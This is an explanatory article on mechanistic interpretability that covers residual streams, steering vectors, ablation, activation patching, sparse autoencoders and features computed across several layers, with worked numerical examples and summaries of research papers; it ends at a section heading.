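# Concepts computed across layers and token positions, and why editing one site often fails

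## The residual stream, and what an edit at one site can reach

Activation editing methods change what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Researchers look for the trace of a concept in those numbers, such as the refusal of harmful requests or positive sentiment. They then strengthen it, remove it or swap it for another, and observe the effect on the text. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, where a way to control a model precisely and with little compute would be useful.

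Most such edits target a single layer of the model, and some target a single word. But many concepts form gradually over many layers or are represented at several words at once, so an edit in one place misses part of what the model uses. How much it misses varies widely, and sometimes editing one well-chosen place is enough.

### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately.

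An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The weights for all pairs of tokens make up the attention pattern. The head then uses the weights to average the values and writes the result at the token the query came from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing which tokens to move information from, which depends on the queries and keys, as separable from determining what information to move, which depends on the values.

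Neither part of a layer overwrites a token's vector. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the update, which in slightly simpler notation is:

h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l, t) is the vector of token t after l layers, and h(0, t) is its starting vector. The attention part of layer l+1 reads row l of these vectors, and the MLP then reads h(l, t) with the attention output added. Each part first rescales its input, which the equation leaves out. Unrolling the equation gives h(l, t) as the starting vector plus everything the first l layers have added at that token. This running sum, called the residual stream, does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

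The activations can be pictured as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. A site is one cell, which holds the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. The model predicts the next token from the last cell of the top row. A single-site intervention in the strict sense changes one cell, while a single-layer edit changes many or all of the cells in one row.

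### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a sentence naming a landmark. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. The dot product of h with that direction then measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction to h strengthens the feature. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also warn that a model may represent refusal in other ways besides a direction that steers it.

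Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions or neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress artificial features and then recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features, at right angles to each other, when all five were often active. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the network represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, so an edit aimed at one concept slightly disturbs others. For example, if two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, adding 10 units of the first also adds 1 unit to the reading of the second. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which are its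 usual sign, can arise in other ways.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate overlapping features. It is a second network, trained to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with weight λ, pushes the coefficients towards zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature the model uses. An ordinary SAE covers only one row of the grid, so it doesn't link a latent in that row to a latent for the same property ten layers up.

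### Adding, ablating and patching

To strengthen or weaken a concept, researchers add a steering vector a·v to h, where v is the concept's direction and the number a sets the strength. This shifts every h by the same amount, whereas the change from ablating a direction depends on h. With v scaled to length one, ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), adding v with a = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablating v gives (0, 4).

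*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the usual pair of edits. It adds a direction to test whether the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablates it at every layer to test whether the behaviour needs it. Ablation at every layer and every token is common, but it is a far larger intervention than an edit at one site. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) ablates a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion in this way. Three language models became less accurate at classifying sentiment, while ablating random directions did not have this effect. The paper's conclusion covers only the direction, not the circuit that uses it.

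The usual recipe for v is the difference in means. Take a set of requests that the model refuses and a matched set that it answers. Record h(l, t) for every request at one fixed layer and position, average within each set, and subtract:

v = mean of h over refused requests − mean of h over answered requests

Taking the difference in means cancels out whatever the two sets share on average. This method is crude but fairly stable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted directions on two separate sets of 50 items, and the two difference-in-means vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for a more elaborate regression method.

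Activation patching replaces the whole activation vector instead of moving it along one direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". An experimenter first saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in". They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the activation at a chosen site with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch tests the effect of that difference alone.

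Patching from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one is enough to bring it back, but breaking one doesn't remove it.

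A patch also carries more information than a steering vector. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a model had to infer a graph from sequences in its prompt. Steering the final token with one general direction did not fully reproduce the effect of patching that token's activation. Particular links in the graph that the prompt had never shown were especially hard to steer.

### The reach of one edit

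Suppose an edit changes only h(l, t). Layer l+1 computes its output from row l alone, so the edit can affect only the rows above. With a causal mask, the attention output at position k uses only values from positions 1 to k of the previous layer, as *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains. Row l+1 can therefore change only at position t and later, and the same is true of each row above it. In a model with L layers and a prompt of T tokens, the edit can change (L − l) × (T − t + 1) cells besides its own.

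In this example, a four-layer model reads the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with each word counted as one token. We edit the residual stream at "Colosseum" after layer 2.

| | The | Colosseum | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | not reached | reached | reached | reached |
| After layer 3 | not reached | reached | reached | reached |
| After layer 2 | not reached | edited | not reached | not reached |
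| After layer 1 | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |

A cell is "reached" if the edit can change its vector. The edit reaches six further cells and leaves nine exactly as they were. At the edited token, layer 3 computes a new query, key, value and MLP output from the new vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) contrasts this side effect with edits to the queries alone. The new key can alter how much "is" and "in" attend to "Colosseum", and the new value alters what they receive from it. Where the attention weight on "Colosseum" is close to zero, the cell's vector hardly changes.

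The two cells to the right of the edit are the main reason it can fail. Layers 1 and 2 have already run, and their attention may have copied the landmark from "Colosseum" to "is" and "in". The edit doesn't change those copies, and because the residual stream is a sum, they carry up into rows 3 and 4 along with whatever arrives from the edited cell. The top right cell, where the model predicts "Rome", can then hold traces of both the old landmark and the new one.

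Information in the starting vector of "Colosseum" has four layers to move two columns to the right. It can take ten routes, counting both direct jumps and routes that stop at "is". Only three of them pass through the edited cell, because the other seven leave the "Colosseum" column in layer 1 or 2. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes attention as paths through a directed graph of this kind, in which earlier tokens influence later ones directly and through the tokens between. How much information each route carries in a given model has to be measured experimentally.

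Researchers can locate the information an answer depends on by patching each layer and token position in turn. For a task of comparing numbers, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports restoring the original residual stream at one layer and one token at a time, covering every layer and every token from the first number onwards. Further patches at the last token placed the decisive step at layer 20, where average recovery rose from 0.09 to 0.55. Information can arrive even more abruptly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. Patching at the closing bracket recovered essentially nothing before the second layer's attention and everything after it. Full recovery after that step was guaranteed, because no attention remained to bring in anything else. The near-zero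 recovery before it is more informative, because it shows that the information the answer depended on was still at another token position.

Editing all of row 2 leaves no route around the edit, because all ten routes cross that row. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the vectors of all tokens at one layer together cut the computation in two. They add that an effective edit may still have to cover several layers, since later layers can write the same concept again. Replacing every vector in the row would prevent this, but ablating one direction across the row leaves the rest of each vector in place, and later layers may be able to rebuild the concept from what remains.

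An edit in a lower row leaves fewer unedited copies behind, but the concept may not exist there yet, and according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), no steering method can work at a layer where the concept is missing. An edit in a high row has little remaining computation to influence, and an edit in the top row reaches no other cell. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector at the second-to-last layer of a mathematics model passed through only one more block, yet it raised accuracy more than a vector at the last layer did.

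### Reading a concept, changing behaviour and controlling every use

Saying that a concept is located at a site can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the concept is readable there, meaning that a probe, usually a linear classifier fitted to h, predicts it well. The model may not use that readable information. Li and colleagues describe a vector with two parts, where the concept is in the first part and later layers read only the second. Something close to this happened in the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but on the harder versions of the task, ablating that information did not hurt the model's performance. Masking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Readability is a poor guide even for choosing where to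 steer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), steering at the layer where a probe read best was about 26 times weaker than steering in the most effective band of layers.

A stronger claim is that editing the site changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a network that predicts the text of product reviews, in which one neuron tracked sentiment. Holding the neuron at zero produced negative reviews, and holding it at one produced positive ones. This shows that the neuron influenced the sentiment of the output, but the network may also have carried sentiment by other routes, which a strong enough push on this neuron would outweigh.

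The strongest claim is that an edit at the site controls every use of the concept. This requires that every route carrying the concept to the output cross the site, and that the edit affect every form the concept takes there. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can still read y from that. Performance collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second, although y is still present in both cases.

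In small models trained to track brackets and other running quantities, Jiang found that after ablating a single direction, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case tested. Neither a large drop in performance nor the lack of one had therefore shown whether the model needed the concept. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. After this removal, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Some representations that had seemed unused under single-direction ablation turned out to be responsible for most of the task performance. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, so a concept stored nonlinearly could survive it.

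## How a concept is built up over many layers

The vector at a single token acquires many concepts bit by bit, over a long run of layers.

### From word pieces to predictions

Many tokens are only pieces of words, so the model first has to join them to represent what a word means, a step researchers call detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at a word's last piece and inserted it into a second prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best and produced the whole word 64% of the time. Across their experiments, most words became readable after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. About 23% of multi-token words never became readable.

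Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found where this joining begins. They split ordinary words artificially and compared pairs such as "po-or", which Llama 2 7B reassembles well, and "err-or", which it reassembles badly. Patching the second layer's attention output at "or" from "po-or" into "err-or" closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful reassembly, more than patching any other single component. When the pairs shared their first piece instead, patching the same layer's MLP closed 53% of the gap and patching its attention closed only 1%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. The attention signal is faint, since the vectors from the three most important heads had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. An edit along the word's own direction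 would therefore remove very little there. In the twelve models they tested, detokenization took place mainly in the first 6–30% of the layers.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what the remaining layers do by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones, without retraining the models. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changes near the end also did much damage, but the middle layers tolerated both. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. In an earlier deletion test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial.

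Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference, which they observed in 16 models from five families:

- Detokenization joins neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering adds more abstract properties. A linear probe for whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences was most accurate in the middle layers.
- Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint, where neurons that promote particular next tokens become common. Their density peaks at about 85% of the depth.
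- Residual sharpening takes over in the last layers, where neurons that suppress unlikely tokens outnumber the promoting ones.

Part of the evidence for the switch from the second stage to the third comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to get a next-token prediction. Up to about the middle layer, this prediction is very uncertain, even though the word's meaning can already be decoded with the probe. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top guesses in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace as they incorporate context.

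These stages suggest why researchers often edit the middle of a model. By then the model has represented the topic but has not yet turned it into particular words. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) supports this choice. It found that inputs from the same domain shared the most SAE latents in the middle layers, while the late layers were more specific to each input. The stages are averages, though, and Lad and colleagues caution that their boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the same sequence.

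The deletion results are also hard to apply to editing. If a model can lose any one middle layer and still predict most tokens correctly, then no single middle layer is essential to most predictions. That is consistent with many layers each contributing a little, but equally consistent with one layer being essential for a rare concept. Such a concept would seldom appear in ordinary text, so deleting that layer would hardly change average performance.

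### Concepts the model has to work out first

Two-hop questions are a clearer case of a concept missing at an early site. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder (the first hop) and then recall his mother's name (the second). The prompt never names Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, so the model has to produce any representation of him itself.

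Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested this on 45,595 such prompts with three Llama 2 models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* For example, they changed a prompt about the singer of "Thriller" into one about the singer of "Superstition", and used the logit lens to check whether Stevie Wonder's name became more likely at the end of the description. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They then strengthened this internal recall and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder outright. Both hops succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and up to 23% of the types showed both hops in more than 80% of prompts.

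A correct answer alone would not have shown that the model used the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) explains that a model can bypass it, for instance if the first and last entities in the chain are often mentioned together. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, therefore removed questions that a model could answer from part of the prompt. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is".

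Biran and colleagues then looked for John Lennon in the vector at "Imagine", using Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. On questions that the models answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, and at layer 27.1 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. The final answer became readable at the last token later, at layers 16.2 and 30.7. Yang and colleagues had seen the clearest sign of the bridge entity much higher, at the top of Llama 2 7B. The methods explain at least part of this difference, because an early vector can encode an entity whose name the logit lens does not yet rank among the top tokens, as Biran and colleagues point out.

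Ablating John Lennon's direction at "Imagine" after layer 3 of Llama 2 7B would usually remove nothing, but adding a concept early can sometimes work. Biran and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. For 32–66% of these questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This range measures how often patching could help, since a single working pair counted as a success. The result still qualifies the claim in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that no steering method can work at a layer where the concept is missing, because early layers can sometimes use a representation they would not yet have received, at least when a patch supplies the whole vector.

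Later studies mostly find the same order of steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity had formed by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose only in later layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) extended the test to four hops and found that later hops were handled in deeper layers.

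However, this order can reverse in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to natural questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question became readable at the last token at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject token (layer 5.61). They saw no such inversion with two-hop questions. They propose that shallow layers recall many loosely related facts at once and deeper attention layers select among them. If so, an edit that removes a bridge entity may leave the answer in place, because the model recalled the answer without relying on the earlier steps.

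### Ten units from ten layers

To see how gradual writing affects an edit, suppose layers 6 to 15 each add 1 unit of a concept to one token's vector, all along the same direction v, and no other layer writes or deletes it. The vector holds 4 units after layer 9 and 10 units after layer 15. A component in layer 14 that uses the concept takes as input the vector after layer 13, which holds 8 units.

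| Edit | Units that layer 14 reads | Units left after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 |
| Ablate v after layer 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Ablate v after layer 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate v after layer 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Subtract 10 units after layer 9 | −2 | 0 |

Ablating v after layer 9 removes 4 units, but the later layers still write the other 6. Waiting until layer 15 removes all 10, but by then layer 14 has already used 8 of them and may have passed on the result in another form. No single ablation brings both columns to zero. Subtracting a larger amount early corrects the final total but makes the amount at the layers in between negative. Layer 10, for example, would read −6 units instead of the usual 4, an input the model may never produce by itself.

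The example assumes that each layer writes its unit regardless of what the others have done. If layers 10 to 15 instead computed their contributions from the first 4 units, ablating v after layer 9 would also stop those contributions, and one early edit would remove the whole concept. Two-hop questions are partly like this, since the second hop normally builds on the result of the first. Later components can also respond to the edit by writing more of the concept than before, which would leave more than 6 units. An experimenter can't tell these cases apart by measuring how much each layer writes in an unedited run, and has to make the edit and measure how the later layers change.

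### When the direction changes between layers

The calculation also assumed that v stays the same, but the direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer, which researchers call feature drift. Suppose the directions for one concept at layers 9 and 15 both have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5. An edit that adds 10 units along the layer 9 direction then adds only 5 along the layer 15 direction. The rest of the edit, about 8.7 units, is at right angles to the layer 15 direction and may disturb something else.

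Using a direction from the wrong layer weakens ablation more than it weakens addition. Suppose the layer-9 and layer-15 directions have cosine similarity 0.5, and a vector at layer 15 holds 10 units of the concept along the layer-15 direction, with the rest of the vector orthogonal to the layer-9 direction. Its dot product with the layer-9 direction is then 5. Ablating that direction subtracts 5 units along it, which reduces the component along the layer-15 direction by only 2.5, so 7.5 of the 10 units remain. In general, with cosine similarity c, an added vector keeps a share c of its effect, while ablation removes only a share c² of the concept.

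Even without drift, a fixed edit can have less effect in later layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that residual-stream vectors grow longer on average in later layers. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so an edit of 10 units is half as large after rescaling if the vector containing it has doubled in length.

How common drift is depends on what one compares. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used a separate SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small and measured correlations between the activations of latents in neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens. It counted a latent as passed on if its activation had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of some latent in the next layer. Many latents met this threshold, including one for panic in the lowest layer, which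 had a close counterpart in each of the next several layers. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. These figures depend on the strict threshold, since a latent with a correlation of 0.9 to its successor would count as gone.

Some of the new latents looked like combinations of old ones. A latent for Estonia was active almost only when two earlier latents were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for Estonian and other place names. This resembles a logical AND. A latent for the word "Life" resembled an OR, because it was active whenever either of two narrower latents was. Others were more specific than the latents before them, such as one for evidence in court that followed one for "evidence" in several contexts. If these links are causal, an edit that ablates one input to an OR could fail because the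 other input can still activate the result, and ablating the general "evidence" latent would also affect uses of the word outside court. Balcells and colleagues warn that their links are correlational, and in their ablation tests correlation only weakly predicted causal effect. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) tests causation more directly on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, by removing one latent's contribution from the MLP output and measuring the change in the latents that follow.

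Two latents can be active on exactly the same tokens and still point in different directions, so a high correlation does not mean that a steering vector will carry over between layers, either. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features stayed relatively unchanged across layers, which would favour reusing one vector. But the features that persist best may be unusually simple. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of latents in adjacent layers. Pairs with very similar directions also had similar descriptions (a similarity score of 0.682, against 0.157 for weakly matched pairs), but they were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens such as "Matt" or "Scott".

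Latents with the same description may have different effects, so the effects need to be tested directly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found more than 150 latents across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 whose descriptions mentioned coffee. Three of them, in different layers, had identical descriptions but changed the model's text in different ways when used for steering. Crosscoders learn one set of features for several layers together, so they can be used to measure drift across layers without matching separate dictionaries.

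### How many layers a latent spans on one prompt

Lawson and colleagues tried a simpler way to link the layers. They trained a single SAE on the residual-stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example, so each latent has the same direction at every layer. Because additions to the residual stream persist by default, they expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active in later layers.

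Over many tokens, most latents were indeed active at several layers. For any single prompt, however, most of the activity of a latent was confined to one layer, and which layer it was varied from prompt to prompt. To put numbers on this, Lawson and colleagues treated the layer L at which latent j is active on token t as a random variable, with probability proportional to the activation z:

P(L = l | t, j) = z(j, l, t) / sum of z(j, l′, t) over all layers l′

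The variance of L is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. For example, a latent that is active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 10 on another has zero variance on each token, but a variance of 9 when the two are pooled with equal weight. The real latents behaved much like this. The average variance of a latent pooled over 10 million tokens was 54–88% of the total variance over all latents. On a single token, it was only about 1–10% of the latent's pooled variance.

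Activity spread evenly over a 24-layer model would have a total variance of about 48. If a latent's pooled variance were 70% of that, and its variance on a single token were 10% of the pooled variance, its standard deviation on one token would be less than two layers. In the ten-unit example, a latent for v should instead have switched on around layer 6 and stayed on through the last layer. The finding is therefore evidence against that simple picture, at least for the features this kind of SAE learns.

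Short-lived latents may mean that the model uses many features briefly and then clears them away. Balcells and colleagues found some support for this when they looked for latents that had disappeared in the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and saw no evidence of them there. If so, a single-layer edit at the right layer could catch nearly all of a feature on a given prompt, but an edit fixed at one layer for all prompts would often miss it. The training method could also produce short-lived latents. With the main settings, only the 32 strongest latents can be active on each vector, so a weaker one can drop out while its feature is still present.

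Drift is the remaining candidate, because a feature that rotates would pass from one latent to another even if the model never stopped representing it. Lawson and colleagues call it a significant obstacle to finding meaningful features with SAEs. To test its role, they used the tuned lens, a learned transformation, to translate each layer's vectors into the form used at the last layer before passing them to the SAE. Latents then spread over only modestly more layers on a single prompt. The tuned lens is fitted to the model's final predictions, so it may leave drift uncorrected in features that have little to do with the next token.

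## Cross-layer superposition: one feature computed by neurons in several layers

In the ten-unit example, each layer wrote a unit of a concept that was usable on its own. A layer can also write something that means little until other layers add their parts. In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that jointly compute a feature are spread across several layers, and each also helps compute other features.

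### Why two layers can work in parallel

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that this is less strange than it sounds. Let x be a token's vector, and let f and g be the functions that two successive MLPs compute, leaving out attention and rescaling. The residual stream after both is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

If g depends only on parts of the stream that f leaves unchanged, then g(x + f(x)) equals g(x). The sum becomes x + f(x) + g(x), which is what a single MLP containing both layers' neurons would give. The two layers differ from parallel branches only in that the earlier one can influence the later one, and a given computation may not use that connection.

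A model can spread a feature over several layers when it has more layers than the computation has steps. A two-hop question needs two steps in sequence, while GPT-3 has 96 layers. The spare layers can serve as extra width, which may be useful because computing features takes more width than storing them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of this by Adler and Shavit. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m. But a network of that width and fixed depth can compute at most about m²/log m outputs if it must be able to handle any task from a certain family of logical tasks. Shi and colleagues found no published bound of this kind for features spread over several layers.

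Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did fairly little harm. This fits the parallel picture but is weak evidence for it, because swapping two layers with unrelated functions would do just as little harm as swapping two layers that share a function.

### ANDs that belong to no single layer

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) shows how to pack many small networks into a large one. Its construction lines up the layers of the small networks with those of the large one, but only for convenience. If the large network has extra layers, a small network's neurons can be placed almost anywhere in it. Someone inspecting a middle layer may then find "a lot of half-computed nonsense".

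Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), for example, constructed a single MLP layer that computes the AND of every pair of its on/off inputs, provided that only a few inputs are on at once. With 10,000 inputs there are about 50 million pairs, so the layer can't have a separate neuron for each. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, counts how many of them are on, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is therefore zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. To read off "A and B", one averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both A and B.

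Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given input with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then connect to both A and B. If A and B are on and everything else is off, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and an unrelated input C are on instead, only those of the 25 that also connect to C respond, and the average is about 0.05. A cut-off at 0.5 easily separates the two cases.

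These neurons can also be scattered at random over the MLPs of a five-layer network. Every neuron reads from a subspace of the residual stream reserved for the inputs and writes to an orthogonal subspace reserved for the ANDs. No layer then reads what earlier layers wrote, so a neuron gives the same output in layer 5 as it would in layer 1, and the outputs add up to the same total as in one wide layer.

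The separate subspaces also stop errors from feeding into later layers. Computations with several steps lack this protection because each step uses the previous step's output. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), which corrects the error calculations in Bushnaq and Mendel's post, explains that computing in superposition over several layers adds noise that storage alone doesn't, which limits what a network of a given size can compute. To address this, Hänni and colleagues put correction layers between the steps.

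After layer 2 of the scattered network, about ten of the 25 neurons for "A and B" have written their output. The value along the direction for that AND is therefore about 0.4 instead of 1, and the exact share differs from pair to pair. Averaging over ten neurons instead of 25 also makes the reading about 1.6 times as noisy relative to its size. An SAE trained on this layer has only these partial values to learn from. A probe might still do well, because 0.4 is easy enough to tell from 0, but that would not show that the computation was complete. It also would not show that the model used the result, because even suitable random, untrained MLPs make all pairwise ANDs readable, as Shi and colleagues point out.

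The construction proves that a sufficiently large network can work this way, but the width at which the proof guarantees this is very large. Even in the easier case where each input has its own coordinate, that width grows with the eighth power of log d. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs this factor alone is about 25 billion. The scattered version also leaves out attention and the rescaling of each layer's input, and training is not guaranteed to find it.

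### A signal in four quarters

When a computation is split across layers, experiments that test one layer at a time can give misleading results. Suppose four layers each write 0.25 of a signal along the same direction, and a component in a later layer responds only if the total signal is above 0.5.

| Edit | Signal after layer 4 | Does the later component respond? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Yes |
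| Remove the contribution of any one layer | 0.75 | Yes |
| Remove the contributions of any two layers | 0.50 | No |
| Ablate the direction after layer 2 | 0.50 | No |
| Ablate the direction after layer 4 | 0 | No |

An experimenter who removed the layers one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they supply the entire signal. Someone who read the stream after layer 2 would find 0.5 and might decide that the feature was too weak to have any effect. Ablating the direction at that point works only because the threshold is above the 0.5 that the last two layers add. If the threshold were 0.4, those two layers would be enough to cross it.

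The argument applies only until layer 4 has written its share, as the last row shows. After that, the feature is an ordinary direction in the residual stream, and having been computed across several layers makes it no harder to edit. An edit there works for every later component. As in the ten-unit example, it misses only the components that have already used the partial signal.

### Persistent, amplified or split

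A feature that appears in many layers may not have been computed in many layers. One layer may have written it to the residual stream, where it stayed. Or one layer may have written a weak version that later layers strengthened. Lindsey and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own results, in which many latents' decoder norms rose gradually with depth.

The cases can also occur together. In a hypothetical example from the same report, two features are present from layer L onwards, the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third, and all three persist to layer L+4. Separate SAEs for these five layers would find 13 features, although the model has only three. Ten are the original two features counted once per layer, and the other three are the new feature counted at layers L+2, L+3 and L+4.

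An experimenter can separate the three explanations by making two edits after layer 1 and observing how each affects the later layers. One edit ablates the feature's direction. The other leaves that direction alone but replaces the inputs the model uses to compute the feature with those from a prompt where the feature is absent. Ideally, the results would be as follows, again measured in quarters of a signal.

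| | Signal after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, no edit | Final signal if the feature is ablated | Final signal if its inputs are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplified | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Split | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An amplified feature and a split one look identical without an edit. As in the ten-unit example, ablating the earlier contributions stops only the later ones that depend on them. Replacing the inputs has the opposite effect. Both edits are worth making because a model may partly compensate for an ablation, which could make an amplified feature look like a split one. However, replacing the feature's inputs requires knowing what they are, and that takes circuit analysis. Lindsey and colleagues also consider circuit analysis the way to settle what gradual formation means.

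Lindsey and colleagues trained a learned dictionary to read the residual stream just before an MLP and to reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. This separates features that the MLP newly computes from features that it relays. But it would not distinguish a split feature from an amplified one. From a split feature's second layer onwards, part of it is already in the stream, so both kinds would belong to the third group.

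*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly argues that cross-layer transcoders can distinguish new features from those carried forward. Each latent in these transcoders reads from one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. However, the method has the same limitation. If a latent that reads from layer 5 helps predict the MLP output at layer 8, the layer 8 MLP may be amplifying the feature or independently computing a share of it, and the prediction would be the same in both cases.

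### What training produces in toy models

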